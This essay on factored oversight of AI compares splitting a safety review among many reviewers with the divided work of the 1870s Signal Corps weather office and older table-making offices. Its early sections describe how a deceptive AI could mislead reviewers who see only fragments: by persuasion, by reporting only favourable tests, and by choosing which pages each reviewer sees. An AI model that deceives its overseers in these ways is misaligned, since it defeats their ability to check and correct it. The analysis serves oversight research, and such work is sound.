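# Overseeing AI in fragments: what the Signal Corps weather office of the 1870s does and does not show

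## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Factored oversight is a proposed method for checking an AI system's work. Someone splits a large piece of the work into small parts, a separate judge looks at each part, and a final step combines the judgments into one verdict. The judges may be people or other AI models. Part of the appeal is that a group can check more work than any one member can. Some supporters also hope that a deceptive AI will have fewer ways to mislead a judge who sees very little of its work. That hope is less obvious and harder to test, and it raises the question of whether people who see less of a piece of work are really harder to fool about it.

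The method belongs to a field called scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) described the field's problem as supervising systems that may be more skilled than people at most of what a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites an older definition, by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, which focused on the quantity of oversight and described the problem as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI.

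### Why one reviewer is not enough

Developers train a language model partly by asking people to rate its answers and then adjusting the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that once the model is better at the task than the raters, their ratings become unreliable and can reward behaviour that only looks correct. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a model that got high ratings for convincing answers will keep producing them even when they are wrong.

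According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision runs into trouble when an AI agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. More reviewers or more hours can deal with fast or lengthy work, but they do little about missing expertise, and people who lack expertise may not notice that they lack it. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, describes an experiment in which non-experts supervised a chat model as it answered multiple-choice questions. They steered it fairly well overall but were highly confident in some false answers.

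Both difficulties appeared together in October 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and reported full or partial solutions to 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Reading the results takes longer, and one paper, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). A referee who finished one manuscript every working day would need nearly three years to read the whole collection, and would need to know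 seventeen branches of mathematics.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) predicted that in such a flood people will not have enough attention to sort good results from bad. The paper is an opinion piece hostile to all automated proof, but one can reject that hostility and still accept the point about attention.

Mathematics is an easy case in one respect, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For those results, a person has to confirm only that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians cared about, though as of October 10 nobody had done that for the release as a whole. OpenAI acknowledged in its repository notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized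 results could have issues." Safety assessments have no equivalent of Lean, so somebody has to judge them, and there is little established practice for judging such work at scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

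### Two hundred pages and forty reviewers

In an invented example, a town wants to let a computer program control the chlorine dose at its waterworks. It asks an AI system to assess the program, and the AI writes a 200-page safety report covering water chemistry, software tests, statistics and emergency procedures. Nobody in the town can judge the whole report, so the town finds forty reviewers and gives each five pages.

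Each reviewer is an *overseer*, a person or AI model that judges the work of an AI system. The five pages are that reviewer's *fragment*, the part of the task that one worker or overseer gets. The reviewer has a *narrow view* because they can read those five pages but not the other 195. Splitting the report, judging the fragments separately and combining the judgments is called *factored oversight*.

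The *aggregator* is whoever or whatever combines the reviewers' judgments. It might be an engineer who reads forty sets of comments, another AI model, or a simple rule, and the choice affects which reports pass. Under majority vote, a report with one fatal error on page 88 passes by 39 votes to 1. Requiring unanimity would block that report, but it could also block many good ones. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a sound fragment one time in fifty, independently of the others, the chance that all forty approve a flawless report is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45 percent, so the town would reject good reports more often than it accepts them. To do better than either rule, an aggregator has to weigh the objections, which takes some understanding of how the fragments fit together.

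They often depend closely on each other. Suppose the AI states on page 31 that all the dosing tests took place in summer, and on page 164 concludes from those tests that the program is safe all year. The reviewer of page 31 finds an honest description of a test, and the reviewer of page 164 finds a conclusion that follows if the tests covered the whole year. Only someone who has read both pages will ask whether the program is also safe in cold water. Pages 31 and 164 are *dependent parts*, meaning that the right judgment of one depends on the content of the other.

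Supporters of dividing intellectual work have known about this from the start. The research non-profit Ought, which studied breaking reasoning into pieces under the name factored cognition, specified in its *Factored Cognition* that the pieces should be small and "mostly independent". According to *AGISF Week 4*, the central hypothesis is that many short contributions from workers "who don't know the big picture", each with perhaps fifteen minutes to spend, will solve hard problems. Ought studied doing a task in pieces, whereas factored oversight means judging one in pieces, but the same condition applies. How much of a real safety report is "mostly independent" is an empirical question, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* treats it as unsettled. It says that some tasks do not divide cleanly, that parts can lose their context or be underspecified when they reach the worker,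 and that nobody has established which tasks divide usefully.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues for a more modest standard, that dividing a task remains worthwhile as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. Some parts will still require judgment. A reviewer can check the arithmetic in a table of chlorine readings, but five pages on why a certain test matters may be nearly as open to dispute as the full report. An error about that test's importance can invalidate every conclusion that rests on it.

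The same paper warns that if several pieces of evidence share a weakness and the aggregator treats them as independent, the overall assessment will be overconfident. In an invented example, four chapters of the waterworks report describe four tests, each of which would miss a dangerous fault one time in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four tests miss the fault is one in ten thousand. If all four tests relied on the same defective chlorine sensor, and that defect accounts for every miss, then a fault that escapes one test escapes them all, and the chance is one in ten. The four reviewers could do their jobs perfectly and send in the same favourable verdicts in both cases, so the aggregator cannot tell a very safe program from a doubtful one unless someone compares the equipment lists.

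### Persuasion, selection and gaps

A false conclusion can get past the forty reviewers by several routes, and a narrow view affects some routes differently from others.

One risk is that the AI persuades a reviewer with a bad argument. Over 200 pages, it can win the reviewer's trust with careful chemistry, repeat a weak claim until it feels familiar, and then rely on that trust to hurry past a bad step. A reviewer who meets that step in a five-page fragment has built up much less trust, so a narrow view may well help. But five pages are enough for a complete and plausible bad argument, and the case for protection is stronger when the inputs are far smaller. In the strictest version, low-bandwidth oversight, an overseer sees only inputs from a set small enough to test for misleading ones.

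Selected evidence works differently, because it can mislead without any false statement. Suppose the AI ran sixty tests and wrote up only the forty-five that went well. Every sentence about those forty-five is true, and the reasoning from them may be valid. Showing each reviewer only a fragment of the report doesn't help when the other fifteen tests are missing from every fragment, and it can hide the clues that they are missing. A reader of the whole report might notice that the test numbers jump from 18 to 22, or that the budget on page 190 covers sixty tests. If the AI that wrote the report also decides which pages go together and what question each reviewer should answer, it selects the evidence a second time.

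Other faults lie between fragments, like the mismatch between the summer tests and the year-round conclusion. Narrowing each reviewer's view makes these faults harder to catch, because nobody sees both fragments. An AI that wanted to deceive the town could spread a contradiction over two distant pages, but an honest AI could do the same by accident, and the reviewers would be no better placed to notice. Dividing up a text can also lose information when there is no error. *AGISF Week 4* mentions a language model that summarized books by summarizing sections and then summarizing the summaries. Most of the results were good, but the method could miss the high-level plot, which no single section contains.

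OpenAI's mathematical release provided a real example of dependent parts within a day, when the company withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers used. A referee who received only one of those two papers and assumed the construction was valid could have found every later step correct and approved a result that had not been proved. The sign error was local, so a referee who saw only the right page could have caught it. But that referee could not have said which other results it affected without knowing which papers depended on which. The release has many such dependencies. For instance, the 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers depended on two other new results in the collection that were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues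 wrote.

So the forty reviewers may be less likely than one reader of the whole report to accept a bad argument, but more likely to miss a contradiction. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the fragments, how many of the parts depend on one another, and how much the aggregator can see.

### Speed, cheap labour and protection

People have long divided up mental work, mostly for reasons unrelated to deception. The success of one kind of division doesn't necessarily support another, so the reasons need separating.

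Speed is the clearest benefit of dividing the work. At three minutes a page, one person needs ten hours to read the waterworks report, while forty people who split it and read at once need fifteen minutes, plus the time the aggregator takes. Showing that the work finished sooner and came out no worse is enough to establish this benefit.

Another reason to divide the work is to save on labour. Someone who can judge the entire report would be rare and expensive, if such a person exists, while someone who can check a table of readings is easy to find. The same reasoning applies to specialists, who are not cheap but are each limited to one field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a protocol for tasks beyond any single expert's ability. Experts provide complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without requiring them to know the right one,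 and the protocol combines many of these weak judgments to estimate how well an AI system performs. Evidence that division saves on labour has to show that less skilled or more specialized people, working on parts, did as well as a fully competent person would have done with the whole.

Showing that divided work protects against deception takes a different kind of evidence. Someone or something must be trying to mislead the workers, and workers with narrow views must resist it better than workers who can see everything. A calculating office that met its deadlines for twenty years with low-paid clerks may show a great deal about speed and labour, but not about deception, because columns of figures do not change to exploit a clerk's weaknesses. Conversely, a divided review that was slow and expensive could still be worth having if it stopped an AI from deceiving its overseers.

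The reasons can also conflict. A manager who wants speed or cheap labour has good reason to let the reviewer of page 164 walk down the corridor and ask about page 31. If the purpose is protection, the designer of the system may want to forbid that conversation, because a misleading message can spread through it.

### The weather office, and the evidence

In the 1870s the US Army Signal Corps ran the national weather service. A small group of clerks prepared each weather report against a deadline, with each clerk responsible for part of the data. In a later visitor's account, which the National Weather Service reprinted as *The Weather Forecast Center in 1888* (1978), six clerks spent about two hours receiving and charting the observations. One trained officer then looked over all the charts and issued the forecast.

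No known source applies this practice to the oversight of AI. This report argues by analogy, so it has to show which features of the weather office a divided review of AI work would share. An AI might try to deceive its reviewers, which a barometer could not do, and the officer who made the final judgment in the weather office did not have a narrow view.

The weather office is one of several calculating offices whose records provide evidence on how far people can divide mental work and what it takes to catch their errors. Theory, some of it mathematical, bears on whether seeing only a small part of the work protects an overseer, and on when checking a small part can substitute for checking the whole. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people judged a task after seeing only part of it, and from tests in which language models did the judging instead. There are also some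 reports from systems in use.

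## How the Signal Corps weather office divided its work

The visitor who counted the six clerks was Ralph Abercromby, a British meteorologist who stopped in Washington on one of his journeys to study the weather. He described each clerk's job in *Seas and skies in many latitudes* (1888). General W. B. Hazen, the head of the service, and Professor T. C. Mendenhall received him in person. According to Grice, in *The Beginning of the National Weather Service*, a collection of official documents and staff memoirs, Mendenhall joined in January 1885 and Hazen died in 1887, so the fullest description of the office dates from the middle of the 1880s.

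Two accounts by insiders help to check Abercromby's. The U.S. Army Signal Service published its own description in 1884, *History of the Signal Service with Catalogue of Publications, Instruments and Stations*. Cleveland Abbe, the scientist who began the national forecasts in 1871, later explained the routine in a lecture to a South African audience. His *The Modern Weather Bureau* (1890) agrees with Abercromby on most of what went on in the room.

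### From the barometer to the bulletin

Three times a day, observers all over the country read their instruments at the same moment. In 1884 the hours were 7 a.m., 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. Washington time, and 147 stations reported by telegraph, twelve of them in Canada. The readings had to be simultaneous so that the forecaster, comparing them on a map, could distinguish differences between places from changes over time.

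Each observer recorded the pressure, temperature, moisture, wind, rain and cloud, and encoded the results in a cipher message of five to ten words. The U.S. Army Signal Service used the cipher to shorten messages, not to keep them secret. Shorter messages cost less, took less time to send and had fewer transmission errors.

Ordinary telegrams waited their turn, sometimes for hours. General Albert Myer, who founded the weather service, persuaded the telegraph companies to clear their lines at fixed times so that the stations along each line could send their reports one after another. In a memoir that Grice reprinted, Abbe recalled that reports from the whole country arrived within twenty to thirty minutes. The companies disliked the arrangement. On March 4, 1871, Western Union suddenly refused all the weather dispatches, and for several days Abbe forecast from the few reports he could get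 over rival lines.

In Washington the telegraph operators sat next door to the room where the clerks drew the charts. One clerk, who knew the cipher by heart, translated each message as it arrived and read it aloud. Abercromby gives the example of New York, 30.0 inches, 79 degrees, south-west 30. The clerk in charge of the main chart found New York on a large outline map and wrote the pressure, 30.0, in one colour of ink and the temperature, 79, in another. He drew an arrow flying from the south-west, with a small 30 beside it for the wind speed in miles an hour. The other clerks took what their own charts needed from the same announcement, and the reader went on to the next station.

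About two hours after the observations, the forecaster on duty came in. He was called the *indications officer*, because "indications" was the official word for forecasts. He first drew isobars, which are lines through places of equal pressure, on the main chart, and then added red lines through places of equal temperature. After that he walked round the room, looked at the other charts and dictated the forecast. The clerk who had filled in the main chart set it directly in type, without a written copy, using blocks that carried whole words such as "Tennessee". About twenty minutes after the officer arrived, the forecast was ready to telegraph to every city in the country.

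### Narrow tasks in a shared room

The table follows Abercromby's description, with job titles in place of the numbers he gave the clerks.

| Person | Task | Measurements he used |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read out each station's report | All |
| Copyist | Wrote the figures down on a duplicating apparatus | All |
| Main-chart clerk | Filled in the principal map, later set the forecast in type | Pressure, temperature, wind |
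| Pressure clerk | Drew two charts | Changes in pressure over 8 and 24 hours, differences from normal |
| Temperature clerk | Drew two charts | Changes in temperature |
| Cloud and moisture clerk | Drew two charts | Kind and motion of cloud, colour of the sunset, dew point |
| Indications officer | Drew the isobars, read every chart, made the forecast | All |

That makes seven charts, the same number that the Signal Service listed in 1884. Its list had the main chart, one for dew points, one for clouds, and two each for pressure and temperature. In each pair, one chart showed how far the readings were from the local normal, and the other showed how much they had changed in the last eight and twenty-four hours.

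The office divided the work by measurement, not by region. The temperature clerk's chart did not show clouds, but it covered the country from the Atlantic to the Pacific, so anyone looking at it could follow a cold wave on its way across. If each clerk had charted every measurement for a few states, no clerk's map would have shown the whole wave. A storm, like a cold wave, cannot be seen in a single reading. A reviewer who gets five consecutive pages of a safety report is more like a clerk with a few states than like the temperature clerk.

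The clerks could also hear the rest of the data. They sat in one room while the reader called out every figure, and Abbe said that "all listen to the translator" and each took down the items he needed. They swapped duties from time to time, so the man on temperature might well have charted clouds before. A clerk's view was narrow because he was busy, but he could still notice if the pressure in Ohio sounded wrong. In factored oversight, an overseer with a narrow view could not notice problems elsewhere, because the system would withhold everything outside the fragment.

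The clerks' work with their figures was also far from oversight. They copied numbers, subtracted one from another and joined up equal values. This was the work of *human computers*, people employed to calculate by fixed rules, usually in a team. Nobody asked the pressure clerk whether a storm was coming, or whether somebody else's chart could be trusted.

### The officer who saw every chart

All of that judgment fell to the indications officer. Abercromby thought that forecasts could not be calculated and depended entirely on the forecaster's skill and experience. Some officers reasoned their way to a decision, while others seemed to reach it by instinct. The job required two years of severe training, including travel to learn the peculiarities of wind and weather at each station. The work was so tiring that four officers took turns of a month each, and spent the three months in between visiting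 stations and doing lighter duties.

In factored oversight terms, the officer was the aggregator, but the clerks gave him evidence arranged for quick reading, not verdicts. He based the forecast chiefly on the main chart, on which he had drawn the lines himself. Abercromby calls the other charts "refined and elaborate adjuncts". The officer knew far more about the weather than an engineer would know about a safety report after receiving forty sets of comments on it but never opening the report.

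The Signal Service valued its maps because, according to its history, a weather map makes the meteorologist "master of the whole mass of observations" in a way that hours spent on columns of figures could not. Dividing the work of charting gave one man this wide view in the time available.

The office moved its clerks from task to task, but Abbe said in his lecture that it had found it "quite impracticable" to divide forecasting between one person in the mornings and another at night, even if both were fully trained and had a complete set of charts. One person had to take full responsibility for at least a month. He came to each new map remembering the last one and expecting certain changes, so if one had not happened, he knew where to look more closely. Abbe reported this as the office's experience and described no trial of the alternatives, so it is an expert's opinion. Still, it suggests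 that a forecast depended on earlier forecasts as well as on current charts.

Abbe pressed Myer to station forecasters in other cities, such as Chicago and New Orleans. He argued that a forecaster there should predict the local weather at least as well as Washington did. But he had in mind cities that published the daily map, so each forecaster would have studied the whole country's weather before predicting his own area's.

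### Catching mistakes

The clerks had 60 to 90 minutes to draft all seven charts. The Signal Service admitted this in its history but added that the charts were "inter-corrective, each chart serving as a check on the others".

It gave no example, but the check could work as follows. Suppose the reader calls out 30.0 inches for New York and the main-chart clerk writes 29.0. The officer's isobars then show a violent storm over New York. The pressure clerk, who heard the same call, has charted almost no change since the previous report. Such a storm would have brought a large fall in pressure, so the officer knows that one of the two charts is wrong and can ask the copyist for the original figure.

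This catches a mistake that one clerk makes alone. But if the observer in New York misread his barometer, or the reader misspoke, every clerk who used the figure would enter the same wrong value and their charts would agree, much as the four waterworks tests agreed when they shared a faulty sensor. The wrong value might still look odd beside values from neighbouring stations. In the *American Cyclopaedia* of the mid-1870s, Ripley and Dana wrote that the "intercorrections of the stations among themselves" removed much of the difficulty with humidity readings, which are hard to interpret one at a time. Abbe believed that instruction, inspection and comparing the reports while studying each map kept the observers accurate. He remembered very few whose readings were so poor that the office had to reject them.

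A clerk with a map of the whole country can spot a station with an odd report, but only someone who looks at several charts can spot a disagreement between them. Neither Abbe nor the Signal Service counted the errors caught this way or the errors missed, so we don't know how often the officer found a disagreement, and the only evidence that the charts corrected one another is the word of the people who made them.

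### Why the office hurried

A forecast covered the next twenty-four hours, so each hour the clerks spent on it left people an hour less to use it. The night's forecast came out at about 1 a.m. Signal Service men in eighteen cities printed it before daylight and mailed copies along the railways to thousands of rural post offices, where farmers could read it that morning. A forecast that missed the early trains was little use to them. Storm warnings left even less time, and the officer sometimes had only a few minutes to decide. A late warning could not save a ship, but one issued too early kept ships in port when they could have got away.

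Doing the charts one after another would have taken far too long. With 147 stations and seven charts, the clerks had 1,029 places to fill in, many of them with more than one figure. In ninety minutes, a single clerk would have had about five seconds per place, even without drawing any lines, while four clerks sharing the work had about twenty-one. Abercromby's hosts told him that even the privates needed all their strength to bear the work, according to the National Weather Service reprint.

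Estimates of the total time differ. The annual report for 1877–78, which Grice quotes, gives an average of one hour and forty minutes from the reading of the instruments to the telegraphing of the reports. The 1884 history gives the same figure in nearly the same words, so it may well be a repetition. Abercromby counted about two hours and twenty minutes. Abbe's old timetable for the morning had the observations at 7, the telegrams from 8 to 8.30 and the forecast finished at 9.30, which is two and a half hours. The historian David Alan Grier, in his work on human computers, writes of "intensive two-hour shifts". The official average would have left the forecaster very little time at the end, and it was possible only because the clerks charted while the reports were still coming in. By all these estimates the whole job took no more than two and a half hours, and the clerks did it three times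 a day, including Sundays and holidays.

The need for speed also helps explain why the army ran the service. The reason given at the time was that military discipline would probably secure "the greatest promptness, regularity, and accuracy" in the observations.

Abercromby, Abbe and the Signal Service all explained the arrangement of the room, but none of them suggested that a clerk who saw less would be harder to deceive. Some people in the service were dishonest. Grice tells of an observer in the Midwest who lost heavily at poker, pawned the station's instruments and went on taking the readings in the pawnshop. In 1881 it came out that Captain Henry Howgate, who handled the service's money, had embezzled up to $237,000 with fraudulent vouchers.

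The service dealt with dishonest observers by checking their work more closely. It sent out inspectors, and the regulations of 1883 required them to examine a station's maps and bulletins themselves rather than take the observer's word for their condition. The rule that came closest to keeping staff apart was a ban on unnecessary discussion of office business. But the regulations also forbade private letters, newspapers and taking medicine from the drinking glasses, so the aim was more likely to keep the office orderly than to keep it secure.

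### How good the forecasts were

The office graded its own forecasts by comparing them with the weather that followed. By its count, 76.8 percent proved right between November 1871 and October 1872, and 88.0 percent in the year to June 1883. Ripley and Dana printed 77.0 percent for 1873 and 84.4 percent for 1874, which would mean about two-thirds of the improvement came in a single year.

The growing team of clerks may have contributed to this improvement, but too much else changed to be sure. The early network had 66 stations within the United States, and by 1884 more than twice as many places were telegraphing reports. The forecasters had ten more years of experience. The rules of the test also changed. Abbe attributed his early success largely to being free to predict only the decided changes he thought highly probable, whereas a later rule required a forecast of every feature. According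 to Grice, the forecasters chose what to predict, and how far ahead, until October 1872, which is almost exactly the period in which they scored 76.8 percent. The later forecasters scored higher on what looks like a harder test, so the real improvement may have been larger than the difference in scores.

The service accounted for only part of its 88 percent score. Abbe calculated that a person without any reports could predict the next day's local weather correctly about 65 times in 100, and that the official predictions raised the figure to at least 85. The stations, telegraph, charts and forecasters together added those twenty or so points.

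The office never tested what the division of labour contributed. To do so, it would have had to compare equally good forecasters working from the same reports, some with a team of clerks and others drawing their own charts. The closest it came to the second arrangement was Abbe's work in 1871. He recalled that his first job was to chart the observations, draw the isobars and write out the day's predictions. But he had fewer stations to deal with then, and his lecture gives no separate score for those months.

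The differences between individual forecasters are more informative. Abercromby wrote that if the best officer got 93 percent right, the worst would get 80. Lieutenant Woodruff, who was on duty during the visit, had scored 93 percent for one month at one place, which Abercromby thought exceptionally high. The officers used the same room, routine and kinds of chart, so the way the clerks divided their work cannot explain much of the thirteen-point gap, which is slightly larger than the office's whole improvement between 1872 and 1883. But Abercromby offered the 93-to-80 comparison as a rough illustration, and some months are easier to forecast than others.

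The service's monthly scores for 1882–83 fell and rose in alternate months, which may have the same cause. They went from 90.6 percent in July to 84.4 in August, 90.0 in September and 85.8 in October, and kept alternating until the following June. Twelve numbers in random order would do that about one time in ninety. Stronger and weaker forecasters taking alternate months could have produced the pattern, but the Signal Service did not say who was on duty when, and there may be another explanation.

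The storm warnings have a clearer standard of success. The office counted a warning as justified if winds of more than twenty-five miles an hour followed at the station or within a hundred miles of it. About 70 percent of the 354 warnings issued in the year to June 1872 were justified. In 1882–83 the office issued 1,557 warnings, and 83.9 percent of the ordinary ones were justified, as were 89.3 percent of those for winds blowing off the shore. Here too the office was judging itself, using reports from its own observers, and the figures leave out storms for which it issued no warning.

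### The office of the 1870s

Grier says that the office divided its work in the 1870s, with each human computer responsible for only part of the data. Evidence from that decade supports a simpler version of this arrangement than the one Abercromby saw.

The division of work seems to have grown by stages. In 1871 Abbe was drawing charts as well as forecasting. *Personal View of Henry Calver* covers Calver's years in the service between 1870 and 1877, when he worked on the weather maps as an assistant to Abbe and others. He remembered telegrams being translated and plotted on blank maps, but did not mention a separate clerk for each measurement. That omission proves little, since he was writing about half a century later in reply to a request for reminiscences.

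By the middle of the decade the office was drawing three charts from each set of reports. Ripley and Dana describe one for pressure, temperature, wind and rain, one for cloud and weather, and one for humidity. So the division by measurement had begun, but Ripley and Dana don't say who drew the charts, and one quick clerk might have drawn all three. The list of seven comes from 1884, and only Abercromby and Abbe, writing later still, say how the clerks divided them.

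The deadline is better documented for the 1870s, because the annual report for 1877–78 gives the average of one hour and forty minutes. An earlier hint comes from Papers Past's *The System of Storm Signals* (1874), a New Zealand newspaper's digest of one of Myer's annual reports. It has forecasts going out at 10 a.m., from readings taken at 7.35 a.m., and at 1 a.m., from readings taken at 11 p.m. Those intervals, two hours and twenty-five minutes for the first and two hours for the second, are close to what Abercromby and Abbe reported later. But the digest is careless. It wrongly puts the central office in New York, and it has the afternoon forecast appearing more than five hours after the readings, which is probably a mistake.

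Abercromby was not always careful with numbers either. He mentions seventy-five observers when the official count of telegraphing stations was about twice that, and he describes seven charts but later writes as if there were six. His account of who did what in the room is more reliable, because Abbe, who had worked for the service for almost twenty years, described nearly the same scene.

Abercromby's account differs from the 1884 history on one point that matters for the comparison with AI. Abercromby has the indications officer arriving when the charts are almost ready. In the 1884 history, the clerks translate and chart the reports under the supervision of the man who will make the forecast. If the history is right, he watched the charts being made and could correct a clerk on the spot, so he saw even more of the work than Abercromby supposed.

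## What other divided calculating offices found

The indications officer could look at a finished weather chart and notice that something was odd. Nobody can spot mistakes that way in a page of fourteen-figure logarithms, so the offices that made mathematical tables had to find other ways to catch their clerks' errors. Three of the four offices described here made such tables. The fourth, which did calculations for the atomic bomb, is the best-known case of workers doing better once they knew what their numbers were for.

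### Logarithms made like pins

In 1793 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for a huge set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables to go with the new metric system, which divided the right angle decimally. Prony realized that even with three or four able helpers he would not live to finish them. By his own account he then opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, read about the division of labour in a pin factory, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

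Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, described how the work was divided in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). The first section, five or six eminent mathematicians, chose the formulas. The second, seven or eight skilled calculators, turned the formulas into starting numbers. The third, which Babbage put at sixty to eighty people, did everything else by addition and subtraction.

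Babbage used the square numbers to show how this is possible. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences go up by 2 each time. A clerk who starts with 1, 3 and 2 can write out any number of squares without multiplying. He adds 3 to 1 to get the second square, 4. Then he adds 2 to 3 to get the next difference, 5, and adds that to 4 to get the next square, 9. Logarithms and sines need more columns of differences, and the last column is only approximately constant, so the clerk needs fresh starting numbers every hundred or two hundred values.

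Roegel (2011) explains in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* that the skilled calculators worked out every hundredth sine directly, and the clerks filled in the values between these "pivots" by addition. Mathematicians had spent months making the fragments independent, so a clerk needed nothing from anyone else's stretch of the table.

Within a stretch, though, every line depended on the lines above it. If the clerk working on squares adds 2 to 7 and gets 8, his next three squares are 24, 34 and 46 instead of 25, 36 and 49. A mistake therefore spreads to later lines, which makes it easy to detect. A supervisor who has already worked out that the last number should be 49 can see that something went wrong without checking the other sums, unless two mistakes cancel out. As a second check, Prony had two workshops do the same calculations separately, and the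 skilled calculators compared the results.

Babbage added a remark that bears directly on narrow views. He wrote that nine-tenths of the third section knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they were "usually found more correct in their calculations" than the people who knew more. This might be true because people who can only add and subtract have no shortcuts to try, and they may be less bored.

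But Babbage gave no error counts, and he was writing more than thirty years later. He also had a reason to like the conclusion, since he hoped to replace the whole third section with a machine. And the comparison may involve very few people. Roegel concludes from the office's salary lists that there were probably never more than twenty or twenty-five human computers working on the tables. A rough calculation supports a staff that small. The computers had to produce about 400,000 values twice, and at a hundred a day each, sixteen people could have done it in 500 working days. If nine-tenths of a staff of twenty to twenty-five knew only how to add and subtract, the better-educated group that made more mistakes had two or three members.

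The most serious accusation against the tables came from Edward Sang, a Scottish mathematician who computed logarithms of his own in the 1870s. Sang pointed out that a clerk had to finish a long series of additions before he could learn whether they were right. The pivots for the logarithms of numbers were two hundred values apart. A fast clerk needed a full day to compute that many, so a mistake in the morning could spoil the rest of the day's work. Sang became convinced that clerks in the two workshops had avoided this problem by exchanging sheets and correcting them. If so, the two sets of tables were not independent, and their agreement was much weaker evidence of accuracy than Prony thought.

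Sang had never seen the tables. Roegel, who has, thinks the criticism is exaggerated, though possibly right in isolated cases. He argues that clerks proud of their positions would not have risked them by cheating, that the skilled calculators would probably have noticed, and that the two manuscripts agree so well that the system of verification must have been sound. The last argument is weak, because copying also makes manuscripts agree. A better test is whether the tables agree with the true values, and the evidence that they do is fairly good. The French engineer Lefort studied the tables closely in the 1850s, and according to an 1874 article in *Nature*, he had already found most of the errors that Sang later reported in a famous older table by Vlacq. Roegel has published 47 volumes of recomputed tables to make a full comparison easier.

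The planning did go wrong, in Roegel's view. Prony left a great deal unspecified about the additions and subtractions, which look too simple to need instructions, and he probably realized this too late. The office also did not always follow its own written method. In Prony's introductory volume, one of the tables starts from a single pivot, but the manuscript shows that the calculators used four. These faults were in the work of the people who understood the project, and more accurate addition would not have fixed them.

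The tables filled seventeen large volumes, in two manuscript copies, but never reached the public. The collapse of the revolutionary paper currency stopped the printing, and a plan to share the cost with Britain failed in 1824.

### Why two computers can be no better than one

Britain had been using duplicate calculation for a quarter of a century before Prony began. From 1767 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, published the *Nautical Almanac*, whose tables let sailors find their longitude from the position of the moon. He hired two human computers for the first half of each year and two for the second half, with a "comparer" to check their work and correct mistakes, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*. The *Almanac* employed 35 computers between 1765 and 1811, according to Croarken's *Mary Edwards* (2003). They worked by hand in different parts of the country.

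Suppose each month's tables contain a thousand figures, and each computer gets ten of them wrong. If the two work independently, the comparer will find about twenty disagreements and can settle each one by redoing the sum. Both computers will get the same figure wrong only about once in ten months, and even then they will probably write down different wrong numbers. Now suppose the second computer copies from the first. The comparer will find no disagreements, just as if every figure were correct, and ships will sail with ten wrong figures in their tables.

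Two of the *Almanac*'s computers, who should have been working independently, are said to have copied from each other and been caught. The temptation is easy to understand. In the 1770s Maskelyne paid the computer John Edwards six pounds and five shillings for each month of finished tables. Two computers paid at that rate could each calculate half the month, exchange results and collect the full fee for half the work.

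Distance makes this kind of arrangement harder, but it does not prevent mistakes that both computers inherit. In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage described a copy of French tables of the sun and moon in which a friend had corrected more than five hundred errors. Babbage found another on the fourth page he looked at. He thought such errors especially dangerous because "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors." The weather charts had the same weakness when an observer misread his barometer, and AI models that vote on a question have it when they have learned from the same material.

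One remedy is to have different people use different methods. Sang explained in *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables* (1875) that, for his own logarithms, he connected each prime number with two distinct sets of other primes, which amounted to calculating every logarithm in two independent ways. The number 7 illustrates how this could work. Four sevens multiplied together make 2,401, which is almost 2,400, a product of twos, fives and a three. The logarithm of 7 can therefore be found from those of 2, 3 and 5, with a small correction. It can also be found from the logarithms of 2, 5, 11 and 13, because 7 times 11 times 13 is 1,001, which is almost 1,000. A mistake in the logarithm of 3 would affect only the first calculation.

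Sang's precaution required somebody who understood logarithms well enough to find the second method of calculation. A clerk who could only add could have followed either method but would not have known that both should give the same result.

### Red numbers and black numbers

The Mathematical Tables Project took the division of calculation further than Prony had. It began in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed. Grier (1998) explains in *The Math Tables Project of the Work Projects Administration* that most earlier computing offices had employed well-educated assistants who could work on their own, whereas this one used unskilled labour. By 1940 it had a staff of 450 and was the largest computing organization in the world, according to NIST, the US standards agency. It had twelve mathematicians, or one for nearly forty human computers, according to the Mathematical Association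 of America's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*.

Gertrude Blanch, the chief mathematician, had a doctorate and had managed an office. She broke complicated equations into steps so small that one person might only add two numbers that another person had handed over. Many of the workers knew only basic arithmetic, and most had never learned to use negative numbers.

Instead of trying to teach the workers, Blanch had positive numbers written in black and negative numbers in red, according to The New Inquiry's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*. She also hung up large signs to tell the people doing the addition that black and black make black, red and red make red, and black and red go to the subtraction team.

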